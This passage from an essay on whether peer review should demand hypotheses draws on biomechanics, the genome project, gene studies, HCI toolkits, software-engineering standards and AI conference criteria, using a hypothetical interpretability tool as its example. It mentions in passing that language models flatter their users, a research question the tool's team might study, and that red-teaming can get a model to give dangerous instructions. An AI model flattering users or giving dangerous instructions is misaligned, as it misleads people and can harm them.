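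The fund therefore paid for what was largely an instrument, despite a strict hypothesis requirement. But Maldonado had a real hypothesis, which gave reviewers a reason to think the instrument was worth having. The case doesn't show what happened to applicants who wanted similar equipment but had no theory to test with it.

The Lantern team could apply for a grant in the same way, by proposing to find out why models flatter their users and to build the tool as part of the project. This would be harder in a conference paper, because the team may have nothing yet to report about flattery.

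### Hypotheses for show in biomechanics

Researchers without a hypothesis can also make one up. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom and the biologist McNeill Alexander tried to measure how often this happens in biomechanics, the study of forces and movement in living things. For *The Role of Hypotheses in Biomechanical Research* (2012), they classified 100 papers, 50 from each of two journals.

In 58 of the 100 papers, the authors said they were testing a hypothesis. Rowbottom and Alexander at least strongly suspected that 18 of these hypotheses (31%) were presentational. That leaves 40 papers that tested what they claimed to test. None of the 100 had exploration as its stated aim.

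In one of the suspect papers, described in Physics Today, the researchers set out to test whether feeding, which changes an insect's weight, affects how well it flies. By their own account, they already knew that well-fed and starving butterflies fly differently. They therefore measured the size of a known effect, which is worth doing but doesn't test a hypothesis.

The survey depends on two people's judgment about what other researchers had in mind. Still, some independent evidence suggests that biomechanists explore more than they admit. Before the survey began, Alexander asked 11 respected colleagues to classify the three papers they considered their best, and 15% of these were fishing expeditions. If ordinary papers were similar, a sample of 100 should have contained about 15 fishing expeditions.

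These two journals also published the other 42 papers, whose authors didn't claim to test a hypothesis, so the journals can't have had a firm requirement. Authors did avoid calling their work exploratory. Rowbottom and Alexander suggest that many would present their work inaccurately if they thought it improved their chances of publication or funding, though they didn't test this. Physics Today's writer gives a more innocent example. Two physicists stumbled on a way to concentrate DNA with heat during a different experiment, and he thinks they left the accident out of their paper to make it easier to follow.

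A proposal with hypotheses failed on Milner's panel because it didn't state them explicitly, while reviewers in biomechanics passed papers that stated hypotheses but didn't test them. If reviewers respond to the wording, requiring a hypothesis will mostly favor authors who know how to phrase their work as a hypothesis test.

### The fight over the human genome

In the mid-1980s, biologists began to seriously discuss the Human Genome Project, a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. It had a goal and a budget, but no hypothesis. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution*, a history that strongly favors the project, many biologists regarded it as brute force and "devoid of hypothesis". The geneticist David Botstein warned a meeting in 1986 against "mindless" big science, and the audience warmly agreed. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, estimated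 that the job would take 100 years. Both men soon changed their minds and helped win support for the project.

Others continued to oppose the project, and in 1990 the biochemist Martin Rechsteiner called on researchers across the United States to protest. Many of them wrote to the NIH. Altmann (1990), then a graduate student at Berkeley, expected little or no medical benefit and wanted the money spent on training and university research. Other letters in the same file emphasize the $3 billion price and the 95% of human DNA that biologists then called junk. One writer, speaking for laboratory technicians, feared that they would lose their jobs when the scientists who employed them lost their grants.

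A few of the letter writers came close to asking for a hypothesis. Sallie Boggs of the University of Pittsburgh pointed out that researchers with ordinary grants also cloned genes, but "they know why, and what use the information will be put to". Robert Bloodgood of the University of Virginia wanted the money to go to laboratories with specific scientific or medical questions. Most of the writers, though, objected to the cost. The microbiologist Bernard Davis complained that the idea had come from an administrator at the Department of Energy, not from geneticists with a pressing need or from the NIH.

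A reviewer who objects that a project has no hypothesis may actually be objecting that it is expensive, dull or someone else's idea, and adding a hypothesis wouldn't answer any of those objections.

The project got its money by going around the usual grant panels. The Department of Energy was used to large technical projects, and one of its laboratories already ran a DNA sequence database. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico introduced a bill to put the department in charge of a national project. The NIH's director had been reluctant to commit while biologists were divided, but his advisers urged him not to leave the project to another agency, and in 1987 he endorsed it before Congress. Domenici's bill did not pass, but Congress gave both agencies start-up money for 1988.

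Outside experts examined the plan for the genome project. The National Research Council and Congress's technology office each began a study in 1986, and around then the planners started to include maps of the genome as well as the sequence, partly because many biologists disliked the idea of sequencing alone. But no panel had to compare the project with ordinary grant applications that stated hypotheses, and no patients' group backed it. The National Academies' *Biomedical Politics* (1991) describes the project as largely the creation of molecular biologists and human geneticists, and the opposition to it as still intense.

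Baltimore's estimate of 100 years would have been about right with the machines of 1985. Better machines cut the work to 15 years, and developing them was part of the Department of Energy's job. Janet Stavnezer, one of the protesters, has since told the NIH's genome institute, NHGRI, that the genome project was "a most important and wonderful project".

One success doesn't prove that projects without hypotheses usually work, and nobody knows what the smaller laboratories would have found with the money. Robert Weinberg, a cancer researcher who had argued against the project because so little of the genome codes for proteins, came to think that the bias was now against research that tests hypotheses. He wrote that small laboratories doing such research had so much trouble raising money that bright young people were staying away.

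While the sequencing was still under way, Goodman (1999) made an economic argument for it in *Hypothesis-Limited Research*. When each measurement is expensive, a hypothesis is a good way to decide which ones to pay for. As measurements get cheaper, collecting everything once and sharing it can cost less than having many laboratories collect overlapping pieces. Goodman also thought that people who look only for what they expect will miss unexpected findings, an idea that geneticists were able to test within a few years.

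### Candidate genes and genome-wide searches

In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene they expect to affect a disease and check whether patients carry a particular variant more often than healthy people do. These studies have hypotheses, often plausible ones. Brain cells use serotonin to signal to each other, and many antidepressants act on it, so researchers who studied depression were especially interested in a gene that controls how cells take serotonin back up. In the early 2000s, a paper reported that people with a short version of one stretch of DNA near this gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. By 2018, other papers had cited it more than 8,000 times.

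By 2013, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link to depression and had few robust findings, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. If none of the 200 were linked to depression and each was tested once at the 5% level, about 10 would still have appeared linked by chance. Most were tested many more times, since researchers could choose among several measures of depression and several kinds of stress.

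The studies were also far too small. Of 103 that looked for a gene combined with an environmental cause, in depression and other conditions, half had 345 participants or fewer. The strongest variant that a large search had found for depression by 2018 has such a weak effect that a study would need about 34,100 people to have a good chance of detecting it. Results were statistically significant in 96% of first reports of a combination, but in only 27% of attempts to repeat one.

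In 2019 a team of geneticists tested the best-known candidate genes for depression. They searched the literature for genes that had been studied in connection with depression at least ten times, and found 18. For 16 of these, most of the earlier work concerned one particular variant. The team registered its analysis plan before analyzing existing genetic data, with between 62,138 and 443,264 people in each analysis. It used eight measures of depression, from a lifetime diagnosis to the number of episodes, and five measures of hardship, such as childhood trauma. The team counted a variant's result as significant if its p-value was below 0.05 divided by 16, or about 0.003, which is a lenient threshold for so many tests.

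One variant passed the significance threshold on one measure, current symptoms, with each copy associated with a 1.7% lower score. Across 16 variants and eight measures, chance alone would produce about 0.4 such results, so one is not very surprising. None of the combinations of a variant with a hardship passed, including the famous one. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

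Defenders of candidate genes had often said that large studies measure depression badly, so the team simulated a study in which half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma were random. Such a study would still almost certainly have found effects of the size that earlier papers had reported. The team's actual data were also good enough to detect a real effect, since childhood trauma by itself raised the odds of depression by about 65%.

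A genome-wide association study starts with no favourite gene. Researchers compare people with and without a condition at sites all over the genome and see which variants differ. Neighbouring variants tend to travel together from parent to child, so the search amounts to roughly a million separate tests. At the usual 5% level, a million tests of variants that do nothing would produce 50,000 false discoveries. To keep the risk of even one at 5%, researchers divide:

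0.05 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00000005 = 5 × 10^-8

With this threshold, the expected number of false discoveries in the whole search is a million times 5 × 10^-8, or 0.05. The chance of one or more is at most that, even if the tests overlap. As with the 20 versions of Lantern, the correction requires a count of the tries but no prediction.

The threshold wasn't enough by itself. Duncan, Ostacher and Ballon (2019) acknowledge in *How genome-wide association studies (GWAS) made traditional candidate gene studies obsolete* that many early genome-wide studies were too small and gave false positives. Geneticists came to trust the method because its results held up as samples grew. The best-known common variant for schizophrenia barely cleared the threshold in 2009, with a p-value of 4.8 × 10^-8 in about 7,000 people. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the variant had no effect.)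 The p-value fell to 2.2 × 10^-12 with about 52,000 people in 2011 and to roughly 3.5 × 10^-31 with about 150,000 in 2014. Candidate-gene results, by contrast, became less clear as more studies came in. Geneticists can also combine many weak variants into a score that modestly predicts who in a new group of people has the condition.

Only about 1% of the variants that the searches linked to schizophrenia lie in the parts of genes that code for proteins, where researchers had expected to find them. The searches did link one candidate gene to the disorder. It codes for a receptor that every effective antipsychotic drug acts on, but researchers had spent years studying the wrong variant of it. Laramie Duncan, the first author, includes her own candidate-gene paper on depression among those that readers should now disregard.

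Genome-wide studies also had far more people, a stricter threshold and a custom of repeating results. Any of these would have helped the candidate-gene researchers too, so we can't yet conclude that hypotheses did the harm. The 2019 study is a good argument for hypotheses. It had 18 of them, a registered plan and plenty of data, and it settled a question that had been open for more than 20 years. The earlier studies show that even a plausible hypothesis is poor protection against false results by itself. Many candidate-gene results still look biologically plausible, according to *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, but they tended to come from modest samples and flexible analysis.

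### Gene signatures that failed

Research without hypotheses can go just as badly. Around 2000, cancer researchers began to use microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tumour at once. They hoped to find a "signature", a set of genes whose activity would show which patients were likely to do well and which needed stronger treatment. Without guessing the genes in advance, they could divide their patients into two groups, pick the genes that best separated good outcomes from bad in the first group, and check the signature on the second.

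Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, repeated the procedure on data from the seven largest studies of this kind, using many random divisions of the patients. The chosen genes changed greatly depending on which patients were in the first group. In five of the seven studies, the signatures classified patients no better than chance. The original researchers had each reported one division, and their results were too optimistic.

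In *Microarrays and molecular research*, a comment published alongside, Ioannidis (2005) explained how easily this happens. He bet that, given one gene and 200 patients, half of them dead, he could make the gene appear to affect survival even if it doesn't. He could leave out certain causes of death, look only at some of the patients, or try dozens of cut-offs for high gene activity, and he would have even more options with thousands of genes.

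He also supposed that 30 genes out of 30,000 determine the outcome of some cancer. Testing each gene at the 5% significance level would produce about 1,500 false discoveries among the other 29,970. Even if the test caught all 30 real ones, 98% of the genes it selected would be false discoveries. Researchers who then looked up what those genes do could probably think of reasons why many of them should matter.

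Checking the signature on a second group of patients should expose most of this if researchers do it honestly and correctly, but often they didn't. Statisticians who reviewed 42 cancer microarray papers found at least one basic error in half of them. One such error is to choose the genes using data from all the patients, including those meant for the final check. The signature then does well on the check because it was partly based on those patients. Ioannidis mainly recommended that completely independent teams repeat the work, because a team that checks its own result can pick the division of patients and the method that make the result look best.

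The gene studies don't divide neatly into good ones with hypotheses and bad ones without:

| | Small samples or weak checks | Large samples and strict checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis first | Early candidate-gene studies of depression, mostly false positives | The 2019 test of 18 candidate genes, a clear negative answer |
| No hypothesis | Early genome-wide studies with false positives, and most of the signatures that Michiels and colleagues reanalysed | Later genome-wide studies, whose results mostly held up |

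The quality of the checks, not the presence of a hypothesis, predicts which findings in the table lasted. Geneticists and statisticians made these few cases famous because they were so clear, so the table is an illustration, not a survey. But it suggests that when a tool searches thousands of a model's components and reports the most interesting ones, a reviewer should ask how many it searched, how many would have looked interesting by chance, and whether the same ones turn up on fresh data.

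### How biology made room for tools

Biologists have created venues where the argument about hypotheses matters less, though they have largely left it unsettled. *Nature Methods*, a journal for new laboratory and computing techniques, began in 2004. Its editors look for thorough validation, a comparison with existing techniques and an application to a real biological question. Meeting these criteria takes evidence but not a hypothesis.

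Several NIH institutes also set money aside for new technologies, which they now support in stages, from a first proof that the idea works to refinement and distribution. The US government announced the BRAIN Initiative in 2013 to understand how circuits of brain cells work, but the NIH's plan for it emphasized tools for recording and controlling those cells for the first five years, and using the tools to make discoveries for the next five.

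Separate funding and journals for tools protect tool builders from reviewers who prefer a hypothesis, but they may also encourage those reviewers to think that tools belong elsewhere. They also suit projects like Maldonado's badly. He built his instrument and tested his theory in the same laboratory with the same grant, and the instrument and the theory each changed the other.

The NIH also changed its general review rules in January 2025. Reviewers now give most research applications one score for importance and another for rigor and feasibility. They also judge whether the team has the skills and resources it needs, but don't score this separately. A project can be important because it fills a gap in knowledge, solves a critical problem or creates a valuable technical advance. To judge rigor, reviewers consider factors such as controls, sample size and the analysis plan. A hypothesis isn't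 one of the criteria. The NIH's standard instructions to applicants give testing a hypothesis as one example of a project's aim and developing new technology as another.

A rule change may not alter how reviewers behave. Kern (2013), in *Inferential statistics, power estimates, and study design formalities*, complained that the NIH had recognized its bias against exploratory work a decade earlier and changed its review process, but that the bias remained. Kern is a cancer researcher with strong opinions on the subject who wants more money for quick exploration. But Milner's colleague on the panel didn't need a written rule to reject a proposal for lacking a hypothesis, so deleting the rule wouldn't necessarily have changed his mind.

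Kern also thinks simple description, such as counting and plotting what happened, is an efficient way to develop a new technique, because a big improvement is obvious without a formal test. He considers formal tests more useful later, for telling apart finished techniques that differ only slightly. This distinction would help with tool papers, and it is close to Lange and colleagues' view that strict tests should come after a method's first paper.

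People who defend methods papers often point out how heavily other scientists cite them. In 2014, the journal *Nature* ranked the most cited papers of all time. First place went to a 1951 paper by Oliver Lowry and colleagues on measuring the amount of protein in a solution. It had more than 305,000 citations. The next two papers also described laboratory methods for working with proteins.

This is good evidence that a method can be very useful without explaining anything about nature, but weak evidence about peer review. Scientists cite a method because they used it, and thousands may use a routine one. The 100 most successful papers are also a poor guide to the typical methods paper, which may get hardly any citations. And every paper on the list got past its reviewers, so the list would omit an equally good method whose inventors gave up after reviewers rejected it for lacking a hypothesis.

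## Human–computer interaction and software engineering: how tools are judged

Researchers in human–computer interaction and software engineering publish tools for other people to use, so their work resembles Lantern more closely than a genome map does. They have argued for about 20 years over how reviewers should judge these tools. Reviewers in these fields mostly asked for a particular kind of experiment rather than explicitly for a hypothesis, but the experiment usually required one.

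### The demand for a usability study

Human–computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. Its standard test is the usability study, in which researchers give people set tasks and record how long they take, how many mistakes they make and whether they like the system. A controlled study, in which people also do the tasks with an older design, is a good way to compare two menus.

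HCI researchers also build toolkits, which programmers use to make interactive software. A toolkit might handle the signals from touch sensors, so that a designer can try out a new device without writing the code to do so. *Evaluation Strategies for HCI Toolkit Research* (Ledo, Houben and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers find toolkit papers hard to publish. Some people dismiss toolkits as mere engineering, and toolkit builders sometimes have to supply a particular kind of evaluation whether or not it suits their claims.

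In its 2008 guide, CHI, the field's best-known conference, advised people submitting a new interface or design tool that they would "probably want to" test its effectiveness. Greenberg and Buxton, who had served on HCI program committees on and off for a combined five decades, wrote in *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)* (2008) that the expectation was much firmer in practice. They said that authors and reviewers both believed a paper about a new system needed a usability evaluation to have a chance of acceptance, and that colleagues often told them it had better be a quantitative one.

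They also cite a count of CHI papers over 24 years. The share with an evaluation rose until almost all accepted papers had one, and about 70% of recent evaluations were quantitative usability studies. The count doesn't show why authors included evaluations. Some may have feared the reviewers, while others may have come to think that evaluation was a good idea.

A usability study of a new technique tests a hypothesis. Greenberg and Buxton give its general form, which is that people perform better with the new technique than with the old one. A reviewer who insists on such a study therefore requires a narrow kind of hypothesis, one about how well people do on short tasks.

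### Why usability tests suit toolkits badly

In 2007 the computer scientist Dan Olsen identified three assumptions behind usability tests that complex systems rarely meet.

The first is that people can walk up to the system and use it with little training. A programmer may need weeks to learn a toolkit, so a two-hour session would mostly measure how unfamiliar the toolkit is, and would favor any older tool the participants already knew.

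The second is that researchers can set everyone the same task and compare the results. But people use a toolkit to make many different things, so any one task covers only a small part of what it can do. If the toolkit makes something possible for the first time, older systems may not be able to do the task.

The third is that a small problem can stand in for a large one. A toolkit that saves time on a ten-minute exercise may become unmanageable in a program that takes a year to write, while one that seems cumbersome in the exercise may be worth the effort only in the large program.

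Olsen described a "usability trap", in which researchers who know they will need a usability test may build only what such a test can measure. He also described a "fatal flaw fallacy", in which reviewers look for something important that the system lacks and treat its absence as a reason to reject the paper. A small research team can't match the quality of a commercial product, so reviewers who look for a flaw will always find one.

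Olsen proposed other criteria. Authors should say who the tool is for, what tasks it helps with and in what situations, and then argue for its merits. It might solve a problem that nobody had solved before, or work on many different problems. It might let new groups of people do the work, as interface builders did for artists and designers. It might also combine well with other software, scale to large problems, or reduce what he called solution viscosity, the effort it takes to try out alternative designs.

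One way to reduce that effort is "expressive match", which means letting people tell the tool what they want in terms close to how they think about the problem. For choosing a colour, an on-screen palette is a better match than a six-character code. Olsen suggested testing this by asking people to correct a flawed design with each. So he was not against experiments, but he wanted them to test the particular merit that the authors claimed.

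These criteria work better for tools that make things than for tools that measure things. A designer who uses a toolkit to build a music player can see whether the player works, but a researcher can't see whether the ten components Lantern lists are the right ones. Lantern could be general, quick to use and easy to combine with other software even if its results were wrong for every model.

### Early ideas and weak tests

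Greenberg and Buxton had used usability studies for decades and thought the studies were often the right method. They objected to evaluation done "by rule" rather than "by thought", which they believed could suppress good ideas and make weak ones look sound.

An early version of a system has many rough or missing parts. If researchers test it as though it were nearly finished, they will find serious problems, especially when they compare it with a technique that other people have refined for years. The usual evaluation methods are also better at finding problems than benefits. Even when the idea survives, its inventors may spend their time fixing these problems when they should be considering quite different designs.

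Greenberg and Buxton take their examples from the history of technology. In 1963 Ivan Sutherland produced Sketchpad, a drawing program that people operated with a light pen, buttons, switches and knobs. It was extremely influential in computer graphics. Sutherland did not evaluate it, and Greenberg and Buxton think it would have done badly if he had, because the controls were complicated and the display was poor. Douglas Engelbart's 1968 demonstration of his NLS system influenced graphical interfaces and hypertext. He had highly trained office workers in mind, so a usability test would have involved the wrong users and tasks.

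These are all famous successes, and the essay doesn't count the untested systems that came to nothing. A reviewer in 1963 would have had to tell Sketchpad apart from those. The examples show that a poor score on an early usability test is weak evidence against an idea, but they don't show that reviewers can recognize a good idea without a test.

Greenberg and Buxton also use the example of Guglielmo Marconi, who tested radio across the Atlantic in 1901 by listening for the three clicks of the letter S in Morse code. He heard them faintly, but many scientists thought he had mistaken atmospheric noise for a signal. Greenberg and Buxton argue that this would have been an unimpressive usability test of an invention that changed the world. But the example partly undermines their argument, because the sceptics' question was a good one and a better test could have answered it. If the sender had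 picked 20 letters at random and Marconi had written them down correctly, noise would have been a very poor explanation.

Weak ideas benefit because researchers can choose the test. They usually look for a situation that favors their new technique, often without realizing it. A positive result is then an existence proof, which shows that the technique is better in at least one case. Greenberg and Buxton say it would be surprising if a researcher couldn't find such a case. The paper then has a hypothesis, a controlled experiment and a positive result, but the hypothesis was never likely to fail. Lantern's easy test with 11 components has the same weakness.

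Later studies could find the technique's limits, but Greenberg and Buxton say that reviewers tended to reject such studies because "it has been done before". CHI reviewers therefore demanded a first evaluation, which was usually weak, and discouraged the stricter ones that should have followed.

They would accept an existence proof for a really new invention and require a risky hypothesis test for a small variation on an established one. Lange and colleagues and Kern reached similar conclusions about biostatistics and laboratory techniques. This rule is hard to apply consistently, though, because authors and reviewers will often disagree about how new an invention is.

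Some HCI researchers had already moved to other conferences, partly because of the demand for evaluation. UIST, a conference on interface software and technology, wanted papers to include an evaluation but did not require one if the design was inspiring and well argued. Even there, Greenberg and Buxton noted, people were debating whether reviewers had come to expect evaluations, in which case moving to a separate venue would not help much.

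### What published toolkit papers contain

Ledo and colleagues examined how researchers evaluate toolkits. They collected 58 papers from major HCI conferences since 2000, added 10 influential ones from elsewhere, and sorted the evaluations into four strategies.

| Strategy | Papers out of 68 | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 66, including 19 that used nothing else | That it is possible to build certain things with the toolkit | That people other than its inventors can use it, or would want to |
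| Usage study | 35, including 1 that used nothing else | That certain people can do certain tasks with it | How it would do on other tasks, in larger projects or with other users |
| Technical performance | 18 | How fast or accurate it is, compared with a threshold or a rival | Whether it is easy or worthwhile to use |
| Heuristics | Always alongside another strategy | Which merits on an established list it has or lacks | Whether an independent judge would agree |

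In a demonstration, authors can build new examples with the toolkit or rebuild earlier work. The inventors of the d.tools toolkit, for example, used it to recreate the interface of a classic iPod. Rebuilding earlier work is more informative in one respect, because readers already know what the result should be like. Five papers had case studies of complex projects, such as an emergency response system. Such case studies are more convincing than small examples. Ledo and colleagues consider demonstrations the most complete evidence that a toolkit does what toolkits are meant to do.

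Usage studies can expose practical faults. One found that a toolkit had inconsistent component names and some undocumented features. Other researchers compared how many lines of code were needed with their toolkit, with an older one, and with none. In take-home studies, students had the toolkit for a week or so and built whatever they liked. This is more realistic than a laboratory session, but students may not behave like professionals, and they could ask the inventors for help.

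Technical tests need a standard of comparison. For instance, systems that track people's movements often aim for 30 frames per second, though authors don't always explain why that figure matters. If a competing system has no published figure, researchers may have to rebuild it to make the comparison. Code length is a poor measure of how hard a program is to write, because short programs can be hard too.

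The heuristics, or rules of thumb, were often Olsen's criteria. Researchers considered how their toolkit did on each heuristic. This takes little effort and can expose gaps, but researchers judging their own work could stretch a definition or leave out a criterion that their toolkit failed. None of the papers used outside evaluators.

Reviewers did not always require a usability study for toolkits, at least at these conferences over the whole period. Nearly half of the published papers in the sample had no usage study, and 28% had only demonstrations. But the sample has no rejected papers, so it can't show how many toolkits were turned down for lack of such a study. It also can't show how many of the 35 usage studies were done mainly to satisfy reviewers.

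Ledo and colleagues think many of these evaluations were of little use. They found usability studies that tested a few unrepresentative users on artificial tasks but were used to support claims about the entire toolkit. They have a stake in the matter, since one of them is Greenberg and all of them have built toolkits, which they acknowledge may have biased them. Still, their advice is sensible. They suggest that authors imagine removing an evaluation from the paper and ask which claims would lose support. If none would, the evaluation is probably there for show, like a presentational hypothesis.

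### Separate standards in software engineering

According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of SIGSOFT, the Association for Computing Machinery's software engineering group, researchers in the field once evaluated new tools mainly by asserting that they worked "because I said so". SIGSOFT says the field then overreacted, until it was practically impossible to publish a paper without data at ICSE, a leading conference. This account comes from people campaigning to change peer review, who may exaggerate. In *Teaching Empirical Research Methods in Software Engineering*, Mendez, Avgeriou and colleagues (2025) describe a gentler shift from mathematics and design towards insight and theory.

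ACM SIGSOFT's *Empirical Standards* blames many of the problems of peer review on reviewers who invent their own criteria, which "don't even exist until after the manuscript is submitted". A single standard for every paper would be biased against some methods or leave out too much, so each common method has its own. SIGSOFT began its initiative to improve peer review in 2019. Its volunteers drafted the first eight standards in 2020, and there are now 19. NeurIPS does something similar on a smaller scale by reviewing evaluation tools in a separate track with its own criteria.

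Each standard lists essential attributes, which a paper must have unless its authors can justify the omission, as well as desirable and extraordinary ones. It also lists common faults in that kind of research and, more unusually, invalid criticisms that reviewers should not make.

The standard for engineering research covers papers that propose a new tool, algorithm or other technology. Authors must describe the tool, explain why people need it, and discuss its strengths and weaknesses. They must also evaluate it with data from a real organization, an experiment with human participants, a simulation, a benchmark, or another method if they give a convincing reason for using it. They must compare the tool with the best alternatives or explain why they can't.

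The word "hypothesis" does not appear in this standard. It lists "The paper does not explicitly define research question(s)" as an invalid criticism, because engineering papers often start from a problem or an objective. ACM SIGSOFT's *The General Standard*, which applies to every study that collects and analyzes data, likewise accepts a purpose, problem or objective in place of a research question. It treats HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) as a fault only in research presented as confirmatory. The data science standard states, "Not all studies need statistics and hypotheses."

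A Lantern paper without a hypothesis could therefore meet the engineering standard, but reviewers would count it against the paper if the team reported only users' opinions, gave performance figures without a comparison, or tested Lantern on toy examples. A strict reviewer might say that 50 small models with planted mechanisms are toy examples. The team could reply that it needs models in which it knows the right answer, and the standard doesn't settle that disagreement.

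The standard for benchmarks requires authors to discuss whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, a problem that Olsen's criteria miss. This should prompt the Lantern team to ask whether its planted mechanisms are unusually active. But a discussion is weaker than a test, and a team that hasn't noticed the problem won't discuss it.

Under the engineering standard, reviewers should expect less data when a tool is more innovative and its authors have analyzed it more fully. That is reasonable for a new kind of programming tool, whose users will soon find out whether it helps them, but harder to accept for a measuring tool like Lantern. Users may not notice when a measuring tool is wrong, and nobody has experience of the errors in a new kind of measurement.

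It is also unclear how widely reviewers use the standards. SIGSOFT said two conferences, EASE and ESEM, had adopted them in 2021. But in its own history, SIGSOFT says only that EASE recommended them. ISERN (2023), a network of software engineering researchers, described them as proposed but not adopted for ESEM's reviewers.

Researchers elsewhere in computing have worried that standards would make reviewers stricter. Kluthe, Becker and colleagues, in *Toward Scientific Evidence Standards in Empirical Computer Science*, report on a 2022 seminar where participants feared that reviewers would use a standard as a checklist for rejecting papers. A computing education journal had spent two years on a proposal for such standards. Its editors worried that reviewers might start rejecting qualitative research, and in the end they recommended a psychology standard without requiring it. Supporters replied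 that reviewers already exclude papers by unwritten criteria, and that a community can at least argue about written ones.

### An experiment on reviewers

In June 2023 researchers tested the SIGSOFT standards at EASE by randomly dividing the program committee into two groups. One group reviewed papers in the usual way, with written comments and a score on a six-point scale from strong reject to strong accept. The other used a standardized process based on the SIGSOFT standards.

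Ralph (2025) reports in *Evidence Standards Improve Reliability in Scholarly Peer Review* that reviewers who used the standards agreed with one another significantly more than those who didn't. They also gave more praise and paid more attention to research methods than to style, and neither authors nor reviewers liked the process less. Scores from reviewers who didn't use the standards were statistically indistinguishable from random noise. Ralph concludes that decisions under conventional review depend entirely on the choice of reviewers and not on the quality of the research.

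That conclusion is too strong for one experiment at one conference. Ralph's summary omits the number of papers and reviewers, and how much agreement improved. If there were few papers, the scores could look like noise even though reviewers agreed to some extent. In July 2026, ACM SIGSOFT still listed journal publication of the experiment as a future step. Ralph is the editor-in-chief of the standards, so he has the same kind of interest in the result as the Lantern team has in a test of Lantern. Random assignment protects against some of the resulting bias, but not against choosing to measure or report what makes the standards look good.

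Reviewers in the second group had different criteria from those in the first, but they probably also answered more structured questions. SIGSOFT had predicted that yes-or-no questions would produce the most agreement, so the improvement may be due more to the form of the questions than to their content.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Suppose a checklist asked whether the paper states a hypothesis. Two reviewers would give the same answer almost every time, so agreement would rise, but both would mark down the Lantern paper. The philosopher Brad Wray has argued that critics of peer review put too much emphasis on agreement, according to Aarhus University's *New article by Brad Wray*. Two reviewers may disagree because one knows statistics and the other knows language models, and an editor can learn from both.

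The experiment is therefore decent evidence that specific written criteria make reviewers more consistent. Ralph doesn't report whether tool papers did better under the standards, or whether the reviewers accepted better research.

### Demonstrations that reviewers can't check

The main objection to looser criteria is that they let in impressive demonstrations that nobody can assess. The inventors choose the examples, operate the tool themselves and needn't mention failed attempts. Greenberg and Buxton summarize a related argument by the HCI researcher Shumin Zhai, who defended usability evaluation methods as flawed but better than doing nothing.

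Ledo and colleagues concede much of this. It is sometimes unclear who would use the demonstrated applications. Some toolkits depend on custom hardware, so readers can't easily rebuild the examples. And authors rarely discuss what their toolkit does badly, which can make the paper read like a sales pitch.

Greenberg and Buxton reply that they don't want reviewers to accept "hand-waving and slick demos" either. They want authors to explain why they designed the system as they did, what else they considered and what problems they expect. Their model is the design school critique, where a designer presents unfinished work to a group that questions the designer's assumptions and suggests improvements. A critique can be rigorous, but it depends on conversation, and a conference reviewer has far less chance to pursue an evasive answer.

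More practically, Ledo and colleagues suggest that authors publish their code and test data, state the tool's limits, and try to break their own claims. If they say that a system can track four people at once, for example, they should find out what makes it fail. SIGSOFT is flexible about the kind of evidence but still requires some. A demonstration by a tool's inventors is not among the methods listed in its engineering standard, so the 19 toolkit papers that had no other evidence would have needed a convincing reason for relying on it.

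The objection is less serious when an observer can tell success from failure. If a toolkit's inventors rebuild a familiar interface, a reviewer can see that they succeeded. The same is true of a red-teaming program that gets a model to give dangerous instructions, if someone competent checks them. But a reviewer can't tell from a picture of the ten components that Lantern ranked highest whether they are the right ones.

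The team could make its demonstration much more convincing by asking an outsider to plant mechanisms in several large models and keep their locations secret. Lantern would then have to find them, and the outsider would publish every result. A reviewer could easily judge that demonstration whether or not the paper stated a hypothesis.

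## AI conferences and journals: written criteria and acceptance rates

The main AI conferences and journals have no written rule that every paper must state a hypothesis. Most ask reviewers to judge whether the evidence supports the paper's claims, whether the work is new, and whether it will matter to other researchers. A tool paper can do well on all three. But reviewers can interpret "new" and "matter" largely according to their own idea of a good paper.

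### What the largest conferences ask for

Lantern could score well on the four main-track criteria at NeurIPS (quality, clarity, significance and originality) without explaining anything about language models. For example, it might count as significant because it handles a difficult task better than earlier tools.

In 2026 NeurIPS also had authors choose one of five contribution types, which they couldn't change after submission. Most papers belong under General. Theory papers rely on proofs, and reviewers shouldn't penalize them for having no experiments. Use-Inspired papers design a method around a need that people outside the NeurIPS community already have. Concept & Feasibility is for highly novel ideas that are too broad to validate in one paper. A Negative Results paper has to analyse a failure that contradicts a widely held belief in the field.

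None of the five categories is for tools. The Lantern team would probably choose General, because Use-Inspired requires outside users and Concept & Feasibility requires a high degree of novelty. If a reviewer complained that the paper explained nothing, the team would have no rule to cite in its defense, whereas a theorist can cite one that excuses missing experiments.

When NeurIPS (2026) announced its paper types, it gave two examples of General papers. One introduced Segment Anything, a model that picks out the objects in an image, along with its training data. The other investigated the "lottery ticket hypothesis", which says that a large neural network contains small parts that could have learned the task about as well on their own. The organizers evidently consider both a paper that offers a tool and a paper named after its hypothesis to be ordinary General papers.

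ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, uses nearly the same four criteria, but its advice to reviewers mentions hypotheses. Reviewers should consider whether a paper has substantiated its contributions, which may involve verifying proofs or "checking whether hypotheses are actually tested by the experiments". This check doesn't apply to a paper that states no hypothesis, but a reviewer can fairly complain if a paper includes a hypothesis only for presentation and then tests something else.

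ICLR tells reviewers to start by identifying the "specific question and/or problem" that a paper tackles, and a tool paper can name a problem. It also tells them not to reject a paper solely because it lacks state-of-the-art results, meaning results better than any published so far.

ICLR gives reviewers two sample reviews, both of papers that propose an algorithm. Neither reviewer asks for a hypothesis. The harsher one recommends rejection partly because the paper never clearly showed that the problem it addressed was real. This reviewer also complains that the paper left out many experimental details and that most of the results weren't statistically significant. Someone reviewing Lantern in the same way would want evidence that existing tools rank components badly. That is a factual claim that could be wrong, so a reviewer can get some of what a hypothesis provides by asking why anyone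 needs the tool.

ICLR, unlike NeurIPS, lets authors revise their papers during the discussion. But it tells reviewers that any new experiments they request should be limited in scope and not significantly change the paper. A demand to rebuild the Lantern paper around a theory of flattery would go well beyond that.

### Warnings about reviewers' habits

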